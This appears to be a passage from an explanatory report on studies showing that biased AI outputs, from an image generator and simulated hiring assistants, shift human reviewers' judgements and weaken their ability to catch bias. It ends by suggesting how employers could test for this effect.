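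The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants looked at six faces of different races and sexes and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

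In the feedback loops described so far, a system's decisions change the data or the people it judges, but in these experiments they change the person who is supposed to check the system. A reviewer who has absorbed a program's bias will overrule it less often, and an employer may take the growing agreement as evidence that the program works. If the reviewer's decisions also become training data, the next version could start with a larger bias. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the model on the later participants' answers, so they did not test that last step. They also don't know how long the effect lasts.

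### Screening résumés with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between candidates for 16 kinds of job, some with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI was biased, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. Some participants did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

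Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links, say, a racial group with high-status words. Taking it made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes about race and status. That is useful for such an easy step, but it is small compared with a shift from equal rates to 90%. The result also does not show that the benefit would last through a month of screening.

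The 90% figure also depends on the study's design. The researchers made the candidates equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little basis for overruling it. Real applicants differ, and a recruiter has reason to object when the software ranks a plainly weaker candidate higher. However, much of a recruiter's work consists of choosing between closely matched candidates.

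People can resist bad advice without realising why it is bad. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave 260 people biased or unbiased algorithmic scores for job applicants. When asked, about 60% of those given biased scores had not noticed the bias, but the biased-score group as a whole still changed more scores than the other group. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were less likely to notice the bias. So if a firm relies on staff to catch bias, those who share the bias are the least likely to catch it.

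Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, found that generative AI could strengthen or reverse people's stereotypes, depending on what it suggested. This fits the earlier finding that accurate algorithms improve judgement. Correcting a model may therefore help its users as well as the people they assess.

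### From laboratory tasks to work

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, working online for small payments on cases with no consequences. Someone who has seen a set of 12 faces for only half a second has little to rely on except the software. Professionals usually have more information. Allegheny's call screeners, for instance, could read the records and knew what the caller had said, and they caught many scores that were too low.

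Professional experience alone may not stop people from following biased AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The decisions were simulated, but the results weaken the argument that only inexperienced volunteers defer to biased advice.

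The effect could also be stronger at work than in the laboratory. Glickman and Sharot's participants spent a single session with the model, whereas a recruiter may use the same software every day for years. Because of selective labels, recruiters also get little evidence that could correct a bias they have picked up. But they talk to colleagues and meet the people they interview, which might limit the software's influence.

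An employer could test whether hiring software changes recruiters' own judgement by having them assess one set of résumés before it is introduced and a similar set some months later, both without its help. If their choices had moved towards the software's, comparing those choices with later job performance could help show whether the recruiters had learned something useful or absorbed its bias. A control group that did not use the software would help rule out other causes, such as a change in the kind of staff the company wanted.
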